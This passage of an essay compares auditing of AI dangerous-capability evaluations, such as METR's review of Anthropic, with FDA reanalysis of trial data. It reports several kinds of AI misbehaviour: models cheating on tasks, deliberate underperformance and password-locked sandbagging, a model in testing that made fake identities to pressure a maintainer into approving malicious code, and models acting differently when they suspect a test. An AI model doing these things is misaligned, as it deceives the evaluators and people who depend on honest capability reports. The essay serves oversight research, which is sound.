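Of the three, only task 17 shows that the model tried and failed. Suppose 15 of the 80 failures were like the other two, nine of them crashes and six refusals. If the model would have succeeded on 10 of those 15, its score would have been 30 percent and the company would have had to add safeguards. Nobody could discover this from the published score of 20 percent, or even from a list of the tasks the model passed.

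This is a tipping-point analysis like the one for the migraine trial's dropouts, and the next step is again to judge whether the tipping point is believable. The model succeeded on 20 of the 85 tasks that ran properly, or 24 percent. At that rate it would have solved three or four of the other 15, for a total of about 24. So if the crashes and refusals occurred at random, the company's conclusion holds.

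Runs that end in a crash or a refusal may understate what a model can do. A test computer is more likely to run out of memory during a long run, and a run may be long because the model is making progress. Refusals are a bigger problem, because a model may refuse the most harmful tasks whether or not it can do them, and a refusal will not stop someone who steals the model or finds a way around its safeguards. A reviewer would read the 15 transcripts to see how far the model had got.

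An FDA statistician can't send the migraine patients back to week one, but an AI evaluator can fix the memory problem, get a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and run the 15 tasks again. If the model solves 10, the evaluator can report that result instead of arguing about how to treat the missing data.

The successes need the same scrutiny. If the model passed three tasks only because it found a file containing the answers, the corrected score is 17 plus 10, or 27, which is below the threshold. A developer that checked only the successes would have reported 17, and a critic who checked only the failures would have reported 30. ChemoCentryx searched in this one-sided way when it sent back the nine avacopan cases. Here too, the remedy is to review all 100 runs under one set of rules.

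Settings can matter more than crashes. Suppose the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of the 65 tasks it tried and failed. With ten attempts at each, it would solve about 40 percent of them:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

Allowing ten attempts adds 26 successes, and the score passes the threshold without any change to the model. Whether ten attempts is a fair test depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying without getting caught, and people can reasonably disagree. The company should decide this in the plan, and a reviewer needs to know what it decided.

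### METR inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an outside reanalysis in late 2026 was METR's review of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build better models, its AI could advance faster than its safety measures.

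METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also varied its method, as an FDA statistician would. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

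This range is of little use to readers because they can't see most of the evidence that led METR to settle on two. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the missing material in general terms, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, Bot Mutiny reported.

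Anthropic had a real reason to redact, since details of how to train models faster are valuable and spreading them could make the problem worse. The FDA withholds trade secrets too, but its own staff do the redacting, whereas Anthropic did it while under review. A drug's manufacturing recipe also rarely matters to whether the trial succeeded, but METR's conclusion rested on the data it had to leave out.

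METR also had less access than the FDA in one respect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR therefore had to rely on the company's benchmark scores for those models, much as European drug assessors rely on companies' tables, though the scores it received were unusually good data. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

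### What the August report left out

The private data did reveal a gap in what Anthropic had told the public. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

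So the public statement was literally true but gave readers the wrong impression. The case is closer to the VIGOR paper, which reported heart attacks only as percentages, than to fabrication.

Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

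METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its own research had shown that people answer such questions badly. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

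The depth of METR's reviews varies a lot, and a reader who sees only that "METR reviewed it" could easily miss this:

- For the GPT-5 model in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it said this had helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and had exposed many cases of cheating. This is the closest of the four to reviewing patient-level data. The published report omitted some longer extracts from the reasoning, according to METR's Lucas Sato, who said the redactions did not affect the conclusions.
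- In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.
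- For the acceleration study, METR had internal data and interviews but could not publish most of its best evidence.

### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. It said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees' and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

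*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. It works out of a research center that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some of its people have close friends at those companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

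The last point seems the most serious. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, a much larger financial tie than METR's, but a company that dislikes its FDA statistician can't have that person removed. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, Bot Mutiny reported. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

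Gyges goes too far in treating METR as useless. A captured reviewer probably wouldn't have published the May and November criticisms, and the November ones came after Gyges wrote. But these reviews show that METR's staff were willing to criticize Anthropic while it tolerated criticism. They can't show what would happen if METR found something that put a major product launch at risk.

### What governments can see

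Governments have more authority than METR, though in most countries they still depend on the developers' cooperation.

| Checker | What it can see | Can it insist? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic, less elsewhere | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes before release | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced | No |
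| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself on request | Yes, since August 2026 |
| FDA, for comparison | Patient-level data, programs and site records | Yes |

The UK institute runs its own tests instead of checking the developer's, which avoids many of the problems in the worked example. Its tests can also find things nobody was looking for. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that during one test its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm. But an independent test can't show whether the company reported its own tests accurately, just as a second trial would not have revealed how ChemoCentryx got its result.

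The US center, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can get past refusals like the one on task 58.

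On September 29, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said the companies should police themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", according to Basu. Under the accord, auditors would assess whether the controls work, which is useful, but they could do that without reading any transcripts.

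The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers resemble EMA's old power over trial data, which was broad but seldom used. The Act also mostly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, so its reach over a model used only inside the company is less clear.

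In the United States, Congress could subpoena the unredacted METR report. Mowshowitz (2026) supports this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though he also thinks heavy redaction was worth accepting to get a report at all. A subpoena might lead to one good hearing, like those on Ketek, but Congress has no statisticians on hand to reanalyze the data for the next model.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

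Some writers want to copy much more of the FDA than its data checks. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency that would classify algorithms by risk and by how hard they are to understand, set standards, require disclosure, and require approval before the most dangerous ones could be sold. Tutt argued that lawsuits come too late and work badly when nobody can explain why an algorithm did harm or who was responsible.

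In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a report on lessons from the FDA. It emphasized that the FDA's influence comes from its control over the market. Companies produce evidence about their drugs and hand it over because they can't sell them otherwise. This persuasively explains why METR and the FDA get such different treatment. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval to release its next model, the planned check on computing power would probably have gone ahead. The report also stressed that the FDA evaluates both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, while AI companies don't have to prove any benefit.

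The best-known objections come from people who take the idea seriously. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the fit in "An FDA for AI?" (2024) and found several problems:

- It is hard to define the product. A regulator might have to approve a model, each update to it, or each application that someone builds on it.
- Nobody knows the possible harms well enough to choose the equivalent of an endpoint.
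- The harm may spread to people who never used the product.
- Many parties build, modify and deploy a model, so responsibility is spread among them.

They concluded that simply copying drug approval would work badly, and that regulators should first learn from lighter rules and better testing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a longer report, discussed some of these concerns and still argued for seriously considering approval. It also made seven recommendations for how to prepare, three of them urgent.

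Most of Carpenter and Ezell's objections are about licensing, and they carry less weight against reanalysis. To check whether a company counted correctly on the tests it chose to run, a regulator needs the transcripts and a penalty for withholding them. It doesn't need to know every harm the AI model could cause or have the power to block a release. The Commission already has much of the power it would need for reanalysis, and could start by asking for the run-level records behind one published score.

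A middle course is to audit developers' evaluations much as accountants audit company accounts. "Frontier AI Auditing" (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes this with four levels of assurance, ranging from short audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Labeling each review with its level would help readers tell METR's lighter reviews from its deeper ones. But accountants rely on standards that took decades to write, and AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet.

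### When a low score is good news

A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities usually wants a low score, and careless work tends to produce one. A broken tool, a short time limit or a clumsy prompt helps the company even if nobody intended it. Drug trials have the same problem when they look for side effects.

So the developer should have to show that its test would have found the ability if the model had it. It could give the same tasks to skilled people or to an older model known to be capable. If professional hackers score only 25, the threshold of 30 is meaningless. The developer could also plant an ability in a model and see whether the testers find it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. That was encouraging,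 but the ability had been hidden in a fairly simple way.

AI developers advertise high scores on coding tests because customers pay for coding ability, but they can benefit from low scores on hacking tests, which make a model look safer. If a model does very well on coding tests and poorly on hacking tasks that need similar skills, a reviewer should read the hacking transcripts.

### Controls, updates and models that recognize a test

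AI evaluations usually have no control group. This hardly matters when testing whether a model can solve a particular task, because models don't recover spontaneously the way migraine patients do. It matters more when measuring how much difference the model makes. To find out whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, researchers can randomly give some of them the model and others only the internet. The same considerations about dropouts and blinded scoring then apply as in drug trials.

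METR's acceleration study had no control group, because there was no comparable version of Anthropic working without AI. It compared the company with its own past, as Sarepta compared the boys on eteplirsen with old patient records, but other things had changed in the meantime. Bot Mutiny reported that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup and called the figure substantially uncertain. More data might have made that guess more precise, but could not have made up for the lack of a control group.

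Speed is another difficulty, because a drug's molecule stays the same for decades while developers update their models constantly. METR's review of the August report covered models as of July 15 and came out on November 5. By then, Anthropic had published the system card for a newer model, Opus 5.5. A standard 12-month FDA review would often outlast the product. But a developer can repeat an evaluation in days at little cost, so an agency could keep a set of tests and rerun them on each version. The FDA has faced a smaller version of this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets their makers describe planned updates in advance, and updates within the plan don't need a new application.

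A harder problem is that a model may pick up clues that a task is a test and behave better than it would in real use. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Reanalysis doesn't solve this, because even a complete and accurate transcript of a test can be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

Transcripts can still help if the model writes that it suspects it is being tested. METR's work on GPT-5 relied partly on such evidence, which is unavailable if models don't write out their reasoning. Records of ordinary use are also useful, for the same reason that the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. A model that behaves badly in a few thousand real sessions has failed, even if it behaved well in every evaluation.

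### Dangerous transcripts and scarce reviewers

Some transcripts are too dangerous to share, such as one in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Reviewers of AI evaluations could work inside a secure system, as outside researchers do with drug companies' patient records, and get security clearances for the most dangerous material.

The danger is also limited to some of the records. Transcripts of hacking and biology tests can be hazardous, but those from most tests of whether a model cheats or follows instructions are not. Even in the dangerous subjects, the riskiest transcripts are mostly those in which the model succeeded. In the worked example, the error was in the failures, and a reviewer could have found it from the error messages and refusals alone.

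A shortage of qualified staff may be the biggest obstacle. The FDA's drug center still had almost 4,900 people after its recent cuts, while METR has about 35. An agency would have to hire from a small group of experts whom the developers pay very well. Companies could pay fees, as drug makers do, but money wouldn't immediately produce people who know how to run these tests. When Anthropic opened its offices to METR, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

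Reviewers could save a lot of time by using AI to read the transcripts, since 100 three-hour runs are far more than one person can read in a week. But the best model for this may come from the company under review. METR mostly used its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. If a Claude model had a blind spot, another Claude model reading its transcripts might share it. A reviewer could also use a competitor's model and read a random sample by hand to estimate how often both models missed something.
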